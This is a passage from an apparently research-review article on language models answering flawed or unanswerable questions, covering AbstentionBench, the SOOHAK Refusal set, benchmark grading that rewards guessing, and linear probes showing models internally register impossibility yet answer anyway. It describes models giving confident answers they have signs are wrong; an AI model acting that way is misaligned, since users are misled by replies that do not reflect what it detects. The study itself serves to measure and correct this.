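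High precision also makes it hard to tell whether the reasoning models became worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones or just more likely to answer. Suppose Qwen wrongly refused 3% of the answerable questions. If s1.1 refused 0.5% of them, its *d′* would be about the same as Qwen's, despite the fall from 71% to 43%. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, precision would only rise from 96% to 99%. The experiment shows that these two models abstained much less after reasoning training, which matters to anyone relying on them, but it doesn't establish that they became worse at telling the two kinds of question apart.

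### Telling models to watch for flaws

The Meta team used a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's question, to tell models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient and to question anything nonsensical, underspecified or based on a wrong assumption. Abstention rose in both ordinary and reasoning models, without a significant loss of precision. This suggests that at least some of the earlier failures occurred because the models didn't check the question for flaws. But the prompt named several of the benchmark's categories, so the improvement may be smaller for kinds of flaws that nobody anticipated.

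A warning can also make a weaker model reject many more sound problems. When Ma and colleagues told models to examine each problem critically before calculating, GPT-3.5's rejection rate for flawed problems rose from 33% to 88%. The paper also gives a combined score for flawed and sound problems. If that score is calculated in the usual way, false alarms can be worked out from it, and GPT-3.5's rose from about 2% to 47%. Its *d′* fell from roughly 1.7 to 1.3, so there is no sign that it got better at telling flawed problems from sound ones. GPT-4 does seem to have improved. Its rejection rate rose from 75% to 95%, while its false alarms, worked out the same way, rose only from about 5% to 11%, so its *d′* rose from roughly 2.4 to 2.9.

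### Evidence that reasoning models notice more

The same group later extended its Unreasonable Math Problems benchmark to 19 models, including reasoning models, in *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026). Unlike the Meta team, they found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 were more sensitive to flawed problems, while even GPT-4o struggled. But the reasoning models often wrote very long, meaningless replies that never reached a conclusion, as Liu and colleagues also saw.

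The two results can both be true because they use different comparisons. R1 can notice more flaws than GPT-4o, a different company's model, and still notice fewer than it would have without reasoning training. Only the Meta team's pairs test the effect of reasoning training, and there are just two of them. The token limit is a weaker explanation. The Meta team cut off the reasoning at 4,096 tokens and demanded a final answer, which could have made a model give a number while it was still questioning the problem. That may have happened on the harder sets, but it can't explain R1 Distill's losses on the school word problems, where its reasoning usually ended well before the limit.

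The scoring may also matter. In the 2024 version of the test, a reply counted as a success if it contained a word such as "unreasonable" or adjusted the problem to make sense. Under a rule like that, a long reply full of doubts could score well without clearly telling the user that the problem had no answer.

### Why guessing pays

Students who don't know an answer often guess, because a blank earns nothing and a guess might be right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the tests used to develop language models encourage the same behaviour. If a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, guessing never scores worse than abstaining, and even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit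 for admitting uncertainty.

Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and tell the model in advance how many. They choose a confidence threshold *t* and set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right then expects to gain from answering only when

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

which simplifies to *p* > *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2 here, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 75% it expects exactly 0 and has no reason to prefer either choice. At 60% it expects to lose 0.6 points and should abstain. Olivia's contest, with 5 points for a correct answer and 2 off for a wrong one, sets a much lower threshold. Answering there pays whenever she is more than 2/7 sure, or about 29%.

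The Meta team similarly suggests that rewarding reasoning models for correct answers biases them towards definite replies. Tülu 3 is the most direct test of this, because the researchers could compare the model immediately before and after the training stage that uses such rewards. Abstention fell by one point in the larger model and two in the smaller. These falls fit the team's explanation, but they are tiny next to those of 20 and 28 points in the other two pairs. Longer training with such rewards might reduce abstention more.

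The models with the large falls, R1 Distill and s1.1, learned to reason by imitating worked solutions, not by earning rewards for correct answers. R1 Distill may have inherited a habit of guessing from R1, which DeepSeek did train with rewards. But imitation could also cause the falls by itself, if nearly every solution that a model copies ends in an answer. Tülu 3's results support this explanation. Its abstention on questions with missing context dropped sharply in the first stage of training, when it was imitating example replies and had not yet received any rewards. The Meta team suspects that the examples included too few questions of this kind. So incentives probably contribute to the result, but on this evidence they don't explain most of it.

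Penalties for wrong answers also wouldn't fully solve the problem of impossible tasks. Kalai and colleagues are concerned with models that are unsure and answer anyway. A model that overlooks a contradiction may be 95% sure of its answer, so it would still answer with a confidence threshold of 75%. A model that responds to the penalty may abstain as often on hard problems it could have solved as on impossible ones. Right-or-wrong scoring can reward models for recognising impossible tasks if the test includes some and counts "this has no solution" as the correct answer, but most tests don't include any.

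### Newer models

The models in *AbstentionBench* are now old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Meta team's comparison with models from 2026. The closest available results are scores for three models from late 2025, dated May 2026, on Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results. Wizwand's *Abstention on AbstentionBench UMWP* (2026) covers school mathematics problems altered to be unanswerable, its *Abstention on AbstentionBench QAQA* (2026) covers questions with false premises, and its *Abstention on AbstentionBench BB Known Unk* (2026) covers questions whose answers are unknown.

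The site lists abstention rates and precision. The percentages match whole numbers of questions in small samples (100 questions for the first two sets and 46 for the third), so false-alarm rates can also be calculated. Each cell below gives the abstention rate, the false-alarm rate, and *d′* with the usual correction for small samples.

| Questions | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
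| Flawed mathematics | 68%, 0%, 2.8 | 62%, 0%, 2.6 | 62%, 0%, 2.6 |
| False premises | 59%, 24%, 0.9 | 56%, 13%, 1.2 | 67%, 11%, 1.6 |
| Unknown answers | 96%, 9%, 2.8 | 100%, 13%, 3.1 | 83%, 13%, 1.9 |

GPT-5.2 leads in mathematics by three questions, and differences of half a point in *d′* mean little in samples this small. The site is also a second-hand source, with no explanation of how the test was run. Still, the mathematics row fits what Peng and colleagues found with contest problems. The three models solved 96% to 100% of the answerable problems and never rejected one by mistake, but they missed about a third of the unanswerable ones.

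The answers to the outdated questions in the original benchmark had changed between late October and mid-December 2024, too recently for any of the tested models to know. A model trained on text from 2025 may know the new answers, in which case it should no longer abstain. Wizwand's *Abstention on AbstentionBench FreshQA* (2026) gives abstention rates on this set of 73% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 36% for GPT-5.2 and 20% for Gemini 3. Unless the testers updated the questions, Gemini 3's low score could reflect more recent knowledge instead of poor judgement.

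Strong solvers from late 2025 therefore still seem to miss many unanswerable questions. The AgentAbstain results for GPT-5.5, a model from 2026, suggest the same. Neither set of results compares a reasoning model with an otherwise similar model without that training, so it is unclear whether reasoning training is still to blame. Specialised methods may matter more than general capability. TIAR, a method built on the small Llama 3.1 8B, rejected 57% of the flawed mathematics problems on Wizwand, three fewer problems than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.

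## Faulty research mathematics problems (SOOHAK, 2026)

The benchmark in *SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains 99 problems that contributors submitted as sound, with full solutions, but that turned out to have no well-defined answer. These flaws were accidental, whereas researchers, or models working for them, deliberately introduced most of the mathematical flaws described so far by deleting a number from a sound problem or adding a condition that contradicts the rest.

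Such a flaw can be hard to see even in a fairly easy problem. One of the sound problems in the collection asks for *f*(1), where *f* is a polynomial that meets two conditions for every real number *x*:

$$f(x+1) = 2f(x) - 5x \quad\text{and}\quad f(f(x)) = 25x + 30$$

In the first condition, the leading coefficient of 2*f*(*x*) is twice that of *f*(*x* + 1). Only the −5*x* term can account for the difference, so *f* must be linear. Writing *f*(*x*) = *ax* + *b* and comparing the two sides gives *a* = 5 and *b* = 5, so *f*(1) = 10. The second condition also holds, because 5(5*x* + 5) + 5 = 25*x* + 30. If the 30 were 31, no polynomial would meet both conditions, but a solver who used only the first would still answer 10 and see no error in the working.

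### Collecting the problems

South Korea's science ministry funded SOOHAK as a test for teams competing to build a national AI model. Contributors had to write their problems without AI and attach a complete solution to each. Nova-Math's *A New Frontier-Level Math Benchmark*, the project's call for problems, offered $36 for an accepted easy problem and $3,623 for one at research level.

The team used AI models to sort submissions by difficulty. A submission qualified for the hardest set, Challenge, only if three large open models (gpt-oss-120B, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1) all failed to solve it. Challenge has 340 problems, including 112 that the team bought from another collection. The authors include 38 faculty members, 25 doctoral students or postdocs, and five medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Problems that only smaller models failed to solve went into SOOHAK-Mini,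 a companion set of 702 problems ranging from school olympiads to early graduate mathematics.

A faulty problem can easily pass this kind of screening. If it has no well-defined answer, the models are unlikely to give the same answer as its author, so it looks as hard as a good research problem. Two human reviewers therefore compared the models' solutions with the authors' and asked the authors about disagreements. The team corrected 87 submissions and rejected others because they contained contradictions, lacked assumptions or had no unique answer. The 99 problems in the third set, Refusal, come from the rejected submissions. Their flaws were accidental, although The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems that have no solution* calls them "intentionally flawed".

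A model scores on a Refusal problem only if it says that the problem has no well-defined answer as written. It gets no credit for answering as though the problem were sound, or for declining without addressing the mathematics, as in "I can't solve this". This scoring separates rejecting a problem as faulty from admitting an inability to solve it better than AbstentionBench did. Son and colleagues don't mention warning the models that some problems were faulty, so the scores probably reflect what models notice unprompted.

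The paper is less clear about whether a model has to find the right flaw. The main text requires a diagnosis, but the appendix on grading says only that a reply should "ideally" explain the issue. The judge, GPT-5-Mini, received the reference answer and the model's final answer but not the question. If it also graded the Refusal problems, it couldn't have checked a diagnosis against the problem.

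### Solving and rejecting

The first three score columns below show percentages averaged over three attempts at each problem. The last column shows the share of Refusal problems that a model diagnosed in at least one of those attempts.

| Model | SOOHAK-Mini | Challenge | Refusal | Refusal, best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.7 | 30.4 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5 | 72.2 | 26.4 | 43.1 | 61.6 |
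| GPT-5-Mini | 67.1 | 18.8 | 41.1 | 55.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 70.7 | 18.4 | 35.4 | 47.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.4 | 15.7 | 43.1 | 50.5 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 66.1 | 13.9 | 30.0 | 42.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 11.3 | 43.8 | 60.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4 | 10.4 | 26.6 | 33.3 |
| GLM-5 | 63.1 | 9.6 | 49.5 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.2 | 8.0 | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.9 | 5.7 | 27.6 | 35.4 |

GLM-5, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, came ninth of 11 on Challenge and first on Refusal. Across the 11 models, the rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order in both and 0 would mean the orders were unrelated.

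Eleven models are too few to say much about this relationship. A rank correlation would have to exceed about 0.62 before chance became an unlikely explanation, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8. Leaving out GLM-5 raises the observed correlation to 0.58. The Challenge scores also put GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B at a disadvantage, because the team chose about two thirds of the problems partly because those models had failed to solve them. Measuring solving by SOOHAK-Mini scores instead gives a correlation of 0.40. These figures rule out a near-perfect match between solving and rejecting, but not a fairly strong one.

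Comparing models from the same company is more informative, because their training probably has more in common. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each solved almost twice as many Challenge problems as the smaller model from the same company, and GPT-5 solved 40% more than GPT-5-Mini. On Refusal, however, none of these pairs differs by more than about two points. The differences between companies are much larger. All five models from Google and OpenAI scored between 41% and 44%, while Anthropic's two scored about 27%.

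Whether a model rejects faulty problems seems to depend more on how the company trains it than on its size, which fits the AbstentionBench results for the Llama and Tülu models. A modest effect of size could still have gone undetected, because with only 99 problems each score is uncertain by up to ten points either way. That uncertainty means GLM-5 may not really rank first, but it is too small to put Qwen3-235B's last place in doubt.

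### Noticing a flaw only some of the time

The abstract's claim that no model exceeds 50% on Refusal refers to the average over three attempts. If a problem counts as diagnosed when at least one attempt succeeds, GLM-5 reaches 73.7% and five other models exceed 50%.

GLM-5's two scores correspond to 147 correct replies out of 297, spread over 73 problems, so it succeeded on all three attempts for at most 37 of them. On the remaining problems, at least 36, it diagnosed the flaw in some attempts and missed it in others. Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed the flaw at least once in only 50 problems, but it was more consistent, succeeding in more than four-fifths of its attempts at those problems.

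If GLM-5's successful diagnoses were sound, it therefore seems to have had the mathematical knowledge to catch many of the faults it missed, like most people who fall for the Moses illusion. An overseer could ask a model the same question three times and investigate whenever at least one reply objects to the problem. Whether this helps depends on how often the model objects to sound problems. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound problem, three attempts would produce at least one false alarm on about 27% of sound problems.

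### Larger models and longer reasoning

Son and colleagues ran several versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 to test the effect of size. The table gives best-of-three percentages. The models in the later release had further training in reasoning.

| Qwen3 release | Parameters (billions) | Challenge | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.6 | 2.9 | 11.1 |
| Standard | 1.7 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| Standard | 8 | 8.8 | 5.1 |
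| Standard | 14 | 12.1 | 21.2 |
| Standard | 32 | 15.3 | 28.3 |
| Later | 4 | 8.2 | 24.2 |
| Later | 30 | 15.6 | 21.2 |
| Later | 235 | 15.0 | 5.1 |

Son and colleagues conclude that Challenge scores rise roughly in line with model size but Refusal scores don't. The Decoder goes further and reports that more computing power doesn't make models better at admitting that a problem has no answer. The table doesn't support such an unqualified claim. In the standard release, the number of faulty problems diagnosed rises from 5 at 8 billion parameters to 28 at 32 billion, far too large an increase to be chance. The smallest model's score of 11 breaks the pattern, but the difference between 11 and 5 could easily be chance.

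The evidence against a benefit from size comes from the later release, where the number of diagnosed problems falls from 24 to 5 as the models grow. Lack of mathematical skill can't account for the largest model's result, because the standard 32-billion model solved almost the same share of Challenge problems and diagnosed more than five times as many faulty ones. The later release also differs in its training, and the two largest models in it use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, so this isn't a clean test of size. (The Decoder writes that the whole Qwen3 family falls below 3%, but that figure belongs to the 235-billion model alone.)

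Longer reasoning had a clearer effect on solving problems than on rejecting faulty ones. When the team raised GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort from medium to high, its best-of-three score on Challenge rose from 18.5% to 26.5%, while its Refusal score fell from 60.6% to 52.5%. They then raised its output limit from 16,384 to 81,920 tokens, and the scores rose to 29.7% and 55.6%. With the same increase in output limit, Qwen3-235B rose from 15.0% to 22.4% on Challenge and from 5.1% to 9.1% on Refusal. Each Refusal change amounts to three to eight problems, so it may be due to chance.

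These results match those for s1.1 on AbstentionBench. They also make it unlikely that most of the misses came from replies that hit the length limit, as some did in Liu and colleagues' tests. If most had, a limit five times as long should have produced many more diagnoses.

### The missing false-alarm rate

The most serious weakness of the Refusal scores is that Son and colleagues don't report how often the models called a sound problem faulty. A model that can't solve a hard problem can always answer that the problem is faulty. On Challenge this doesn't lower its score, because it was going to fail anyway, and on Refusal it earns a point. GLM-5 failed more than 90% of its attempts at Challenge problems, and its published score doesn't separate wrong answers from false claims that a problem was faulty.

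Modest differences in false-alarm rates could change the ranking. If GLM-5 wrongly rejected 10% of sound problems and GPT-5 wrongly rejected 5%, their *d′* values would be about 1.3 and 1.5, so GPT-5 would be better at telling faulty problems from sound ones despite its lower Refusal score. The team could measure false alarms from replies it already has, by counting how many of the failures on Challenge and SOOHAK-Mini were rejections.

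The paper's combined scores don't fully account for false alarms, where a model rejects a solvable problem. One of these scores, Avg-R, is the plain average of a model's best-of-three scores on SOOHAK-Mini, Challenge and Refusal. GLM-5 ranks three places higher on Avg-R than on the two solvable sets alone, and Avg-R puts GPT-5 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. A model that rejected everything would do badly on Avg-R. But a false alarm lowers the score only if the model would otherwise have solved the problem, so a model can still reject solvable problems that are too hard for it without lowering its score.

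*Euston* (2026), a paper on training models not to go along with false mathematical claims, uses a test that avoids this problem. It has 200 true and 200 false statements, one of each from every source paper, so the true statement serves as the solvable counterpart of the false one. A model that calls everything false scores 50%, the same as guessing.

The problem persists in tests of the newest models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a test in which 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, search mathematics preprints for 717 known errors, most of which were found through corrections in later versions. Extra reports carry no penalty, and GPT-6 Astra makes about 15 per paper, compared with 2 to 7 for the others, so it would probably find more of the known errors even if its judgement were no better. Counting all of its extra reports as false alarms would be unfair, though, because some could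 be real errors that nobody has corrected yet.

The way the team found the faulty problems may also have lowered every model's Refusal score. The reviewers looked for cases where a model's coherent solution cast doubt on the author's answer. A set built this way may contain an unusually large share of flaws that models tend to overlook. The solvable sets have errors of their own, which Son and colleagues put at no more than 5% of problems, or 17 in a set the size of Challenge. A model that correctly rejected one of those would lose the point, but there are too few of them to affect the comparison much. (FrontierMath, another research-level benchmark, had a higher rate of errors, as a later section explains.)

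### What people did with the same material

Son and colleagues recruited five teams of five people for a human baseline. Each team had about four and a half hours for 79 problems and could use any tool except AI. Together, the teams solved 50.6% of the problems, counting a problem as solved if at least one team got it. Gemini 3 Pro solved 60.8% with one attempt at each problem. The team of researchers with doctorates scored below the best undergraduate teams, probably because solving problems from many fields in a few hours suits people trained for contests.

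The human teams were given 79 problems, 30 Challenge problems and 49 easier ones. All of them had answers, and none came from the Refusal set. Teams scored only by giving the right answer, so there is no human rejection rate to compare with the models' scores, and the judgement gap can't be calculated. Problems left blank can't be counted as rejections, because the teams were short of time and tended to avoid long problems full of notation.

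The human baseline hints that cross-checking reduces wrong answers. The best team, mathematics undergraduates with olympiad experience, divided the problems among themselves and cross-checked their answers. They attempted 38 problems and got 30 right and eight wrong. Another team, which had two olympiad gold medallists, worked in parallel and competed internally. Of the 44 problems they attempted, they got 25 right and 19 wrong. Two teams are too few to prove that cross-checking made the difference.

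The people who wrote the faulty problems missed the flaws, which is the closest thing to evidence of how humans handle these problems. Each wrote out a solution to a problem with no well-defined answer, the same mistake the Refusal set tests for in models. Many were presumably mathematicians, since faculty members made up almost half of the contributors whose problems were accepted. But a quarter of those contributors were undergraduates, and the paper doesn't report who wrote the 99 rejected problems.

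The team chose these problems because the people who wrote them had missed a flaw, so mathematicians wouldn't necessarily score zero on Refusal. A mathematician reading a problem for the first time might do much better.

The two reviewers who screened the submissions did find these flaws. They knew that some submissions would be faulty, had solutions from several models to compare, and could write to the author when something looked wrong. An outside organisation later examined a random sample of the collection and flagged about 5% of the problems, some only because its evaluators had misunderstood. The reviewers therefore seem to have missed few flaws, but it is unknown how many sound problems they questioned. Their success shows that an overseer with time, expertise and several models' attempts can find such flaws, but not how well a mathematician would do with the problem alone, which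 is how the models received it.

### Newer models

Several of the models in the SOOHAK table now have successors. Son and colleagues also tried GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but report only GPT-5 because it did better than both newer models. They plan to release the dataset in late 2026 and will test models on request until then. As of early October 2026, neither the dataset nor any scores for later models seem to be public, so outsiders can't yet check that the 99 problems are faulty or see how hard the flaws are to spot.

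Models have become much better at solving mathematics problems since then. GPT-5.5 correctly answers 74% of the research-level questions on MathArena, a testing platform run by researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). The SOOHAK problems are different, so this figure can't be compared directly with Gemini 3 Pro's 30.4%. But the average score on MathArena's own tests has risen from 45% to 84% in a year.

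BrokenArXiv, one of MathArena's tests, consists of 87 requests to prove false statements based on preprints from February to April 2026. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that models still frequently claim to have proved false statements, even though the strongest score 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Because every statement in the test is false, a model that doubted everything would do well. *Euston* therefore reports BrokenArXiv results alongside its balanced test and a check that the model can still solve ordinary contest problems, on the grounds that any one of the three would be misleading by itself.

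## Signs inside a model that it has noticed, and training it to say so

GLM-5's uneven record on the faulty research problems suggests that a model can fail to report a flaw it is able to find. Replies alone don't show how often this happens. A model that answers "seven" to the 30-point version of Olivia's contest may have missed the contradiction, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. Researchers have tried to tell these cases apart by examining the activations of open models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect.

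### What a linear probe measures

A language model processes text in layers, and after each layer its activations at a given word form a list of several thousand numbers. We can treat that list as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. If impossible prompts land, on average, in a different place from solvable ones, the step from one average to the other defines a direction. A linear probe scores a new prompt by how far its point lies along that direction:

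$$\mathbf{d} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{impossible}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{solvable}}, \qquad \text{score}(x) = \mathbf{h}(x)\cdot\mathbf{d}$$

Here **h**(*x*) is the list of activations for prompt *x*, and the bars mark averages over labelled examples. Some probes fit the direction with a simple statistical classifier instead of subtracting averages, but these also just add up weighted activations. Such a simple calculation can't solve the problem by itself, so whatever a probe detects must already be explicitly represented in the activations.

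The usual score for a probe is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen impossible prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen solvable one. Guessing gives 0.5. If the scores for the two kinds of prompt follow bell curves of equal width, *d′* is √2 × *z*(AUC), so an AUC of 0.76 means a *d′* of 1 and an AUC of 0.92 means a *d′* of 2.

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, looked for such a direction using reading-comprehension questions like those in SQuAD 2.0. They computed a candidate at each layer for each of several positions in the prompt, added each candidate to the model's activations, and kept the one that most raised the probability of the word "unanswerable". In Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, the chosen directions classified questions from four datasets with F1 scores between 75.9% and 96.4%. (F1 falls when a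 method misses unanswerable questions or flags answerable ones.) Wrong labels accounted for 26% of the failures that the team analysed.

### A signal that comes before the answer

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied tasks that break a formal rule. They paired 800 impossible mathematics prompts, such as 84 ÷ 0, with solvable prompts of the same type, and did the same for 800 Python expressions, such as adding the number 5 to the word "hello". They recorded the activations of 11 open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, at the end of each prompt, before the model wrote anything. They then removed the 100 directions along which the solvable prompts varied most, because these mostly reflect topic and wording, and took the difference between the average activations for impossible and solvable prompts.

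The resulting probe had an average AUC of 0.939 (a *d′* of about 2.2), with results ranging from 0.841 to 0.993. But when Du and Hu examined the replies of four of these models more closely, the models acknowledged the flaw in only about 48% of the impossible prompts.

The models' replies were better than this comparison suggests, because the models also raised very few false alarms. Mistral 7B acknowledged the flaw in 29 of 50 impossible mathematics prompts, and the published percentages imply that it wrongly flagged at most one of about 50 solvable ones. That gives its replies a *d′* of roughly 2.1, against 1.9 for the probe. Mistral's replies separated the two kinds of prompt about as well as its activations did, but its threshold for reporting a flaw was high enough that it missed many. The results for Qwen3 8B fit the idea of an unused signal better, with a *d′* of about 2.3 for its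 replies and 3.4 for the probe. These figures are rough because the samples are small.

### From "a probe can read it" to "the model knows it"

A probe trained on labelled prompts will use anything that distinguishes the two groups. If only the impossible prompts contained the letter π, a probe could score perfectly by detecting π, and the model wouldn't need to register that anything was wrong. Du and Hu's results for separate kinds of problem suggest that this is a real concern:

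| Impossible request | SmolLM2 1.7B | Mistral 7B | Mistral Small 24B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of a series that grows forever | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Greatest common divisor of 6 and π | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Division by zero | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.986 | 0.999 |
| Tangent or similar at an undefined point | 0.854 | 0.792 | 0.674 | 0.852 |
| Inverse of a matrix that has none | 0.616 | 0.554 | 0.919 | 0.958 |

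The first three flaws are visible in the symbols, but finding the last one takes a calculation, as with Olivia's 30 points. The matrix with rows (2, 4) and (1, 2) has no inverse because 2 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 0. On problems like this one, the probe performs close to chance in the two smaller models.

Du and Hu ruled out some simpler explanations. Prompt length can't account for their main result, because length alone gives an AUC of 0.498. But on the AbstentionBench word problems with everything before the final question removed, length separates the two groups almost perfectly. When Du and Hu kept only problems of matching length, the probe's AUC there was 0.799. Difficulty doesn't explain the main result either, since the same direction hardly separates hard solvable problems from easy ones (0.61, against 0.96 for impossible and solvable). However, their five controls don't include a classifier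 that uses only the words of the prompt, which would be the natural test for the π problem.

Testing on other material gives better evidence, because surface features tend to differ between datasets. When a direction was computed from mathematics and tested on code, or the reverse, its AUC fell by only 0.080 on average. The two sets overlap, though, because the Python prompts include division by zero and square roots of negative numbers. Lavi and colleagues also tested their directions on datasets they had not used to compute them. The share of unanswerable questions caught fell by 7.4% for the directions and by 30.2% for a trained classifier, which suggests that the classifier had relied more on the peculiarities of its own dataset.

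A signal could also be real without affecting what the model does. Researchers test this by steering the model, which means adding the signal's direction to its activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes its reply. When Du and Hu added the direction in Mistral 7B, the model called solvable problems invalid in 33% more cases for mathematics and 35% more for code than with a random direction of the same size. Subtracting it made the model answer impossible problems that it had previously rejected (38% and 44% more). Three other models responded less reliably, and Qwen3 14B often produced gibberish on mathematics before its verdicts changed. Language models helped label the replies, and people checked only some of the labels.

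Those tests made good replies worse. Testing whether steering can improve bad replies matters more for repairing a model, and the effect there was modest. Across 16 models, the best steering strength reduced invented answers to impossible prompts by 13 percentage points in mathematics, 9 in code and almost none on reading questions. Past a certain strength, steering only lowers a model's threshold for rejecting a prompt, as an earlier experiment scored by keywords shows. Weak steering raised Llama 8B's rejection rate in mathematics by 26 points without extra false alarms, while steering four times as strong raised rejections by 86 points and false alarms by 81.

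*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026), however, describes a 2025 study by Sanyal and colleagues in which steering along a solvability direction left the final answers unchanged. On balance, the activations of these models do contain something related to impossibility, and in some models it influences the reply. It is fair to say that some models "know" about some flaws, but an AUC alone isn't enough to show this.

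### The angle to refusing

Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction largely controls whether chat models refuse harmful requests. Du and Hu compared it with the direction for rejecting impossible tasks and found an average cosine of 0.087, an angle of about 85 degrees. The two directions should be closely aligned if models use the same mechanism for both.

This result depends partly on first removing the 100 directions of ordinary variation. With the full activations, the average cosine is 0.240, and for Gemma 3 4B on code it reaches 0.781. Du and Hu attribute about four fifths of that overlap to shared topic and format.

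It is also unclear why saying that 84 ÷ 0 is undefined would involve a model's safety refusals. In the closer tests, none of the replies to impossible prompts used a plain refusal such as "I cannot answer", even when they pointed out the flaw. Du and Hu therefore computed another direction, from impossible prompts that a model had flagged and ones that it had answered. Its cosine with the impossibility direction averaged 0.40, about 66 degrees, so a model's internal sign of impossibility and its reporting of the problem are related but far from identical. This comparison is more relevant to the question than the one with safety refusals, though each estimate is based on only about 50 replies.

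Assistant training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot, doesn't seem to have created the gap. In six raw models, the probe already had an average AUC of 0.977 on mathematics, and the directions for impossibility and harmfulness were nearly at right angles. The cosine between the two directions differs by only 0.0001 between Llama 3.3 70B and its raw version. So the training that taught this model to refuse harmful requests did not connect its refusals with impossible tasks.

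### Larger models

The table shows AUCs for models of different sizes from the same family. Xiros and colleagues used contest and college mathematics problems with a missing or contradictory condition, and read the activations while the model wrote its reply.

| Models | Problems | AUC, smaller to larger |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, 24B | Du and Hu's mathematics | 0.908, 0.965 |
| Mistral 7B, 24B | Du and Hu's code | 0.884, 0.944 |
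| Qwen2.5 7B, 14B, 32B (raw) | Du and Hu's mathematics | 0.944, 0.982, 0.985 |
| Qwen3 8B, 14B (raw) | Du and Hu's mathematics | 0.983, 0.989 |
| Qwen3 4B, 30B | Altered contest and college problems | 0.790, 0.824 |
| Qwen3 4B, 30B, reasoning versions | Altered contest and college problems | 0.872, 0.851 |

On the simple prompts, the signal usually gets stronger with size, then levels off near the top of the scale. On the harder problems, it is weaker and size makes little difference. But the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, so the last two rows may understate the effect of size.

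Larger models don't seem to be much better at passing the signal on to their replies. Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, compared the probe's verdict with the written one. On unsolvable problems in English, the two agreed 48% of the time for Qwen3 4B and 51% for Qwen3 30B. (The title refers to languages. Models solved more problems in English than in Greek, but for most models the replies matched the probe slightly less often.)

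### When the signal appears during reasoning

Reasoning models can find a flaw in a problem that isn't visible at the start. When Liu and colleagues interrupted reasoning models midway, they often got a correct "I don't know". They also trained probes on the models' activations during reasoning to detect whether a problem was answerable. The probes became steadily more accurate as the reasoning went on, and by the end they were right more than 80% of the time for most of the five models. The same models abstained on only 18% to 52% of the unanswerable problems. Within each family, the larger model abstained more often, at 35% against 22% for the R1 Distill versions of Qwen and 52% against 45% for Qwen3.

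Probes that read a model's activations while it works through a problem are weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than probes that read only the prompt, because if the model has just written "the problem lacks sufficient information", its activations will reflect those words. Xiros and colleagues partly address this by training one probe to predict whether the problem was solvable and another to predict what the model said about it. The directions the two probes learned overlapped only partly, with cosine similarities between 0.26 and 0.65.

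The reasoning models also had a stronger solvability signal than the corresponding ordinary models in all three pairs tested. One was a small model from the R1 Distill series, and another model in that series abstained far less than its ordinary counterpart on AbstentionBench. This suggests that reasoning training made such models more willing to answer without making them worse at detecting flaws, a possibility that AbstentionBench's scores left open. The comparison isn't exact, because the probe read the reasoning model's reply after the model had worked through the problem.

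Telling a model that a problem may be unsolvable mainly changed what it said. In six of the seven models, only the probe for the written verdict changed its prediction on 23% to 35% of unsolvable problems, and only the solvability probe did on 7% to 12%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 19% and 18%. In the related study by Zoumpoulidi and colleagues, a similar instruction raised the agreement between probe and reply from 27% to 76% in Gemma 4 31B.

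Liu and colleagues used their probe as a monitor. When it indicated that a problem was probably unanswerable, their system inserted a warning into the model's reasoning and prompted the model for a conclusion.

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable problems | Solved answerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| R1 Distill Llama 8B | 17% → 61% | 62% → 61% |
| R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 21% → 74% | 70% → 67% |
| R1 Distill Qwen 14B | 37% → 74% | 70% → 68% |
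| Qwen3 8B | 47% → 75% | 61% → 62% |
| Qwen3 14B | 54% → 78% | 67% → 65% |

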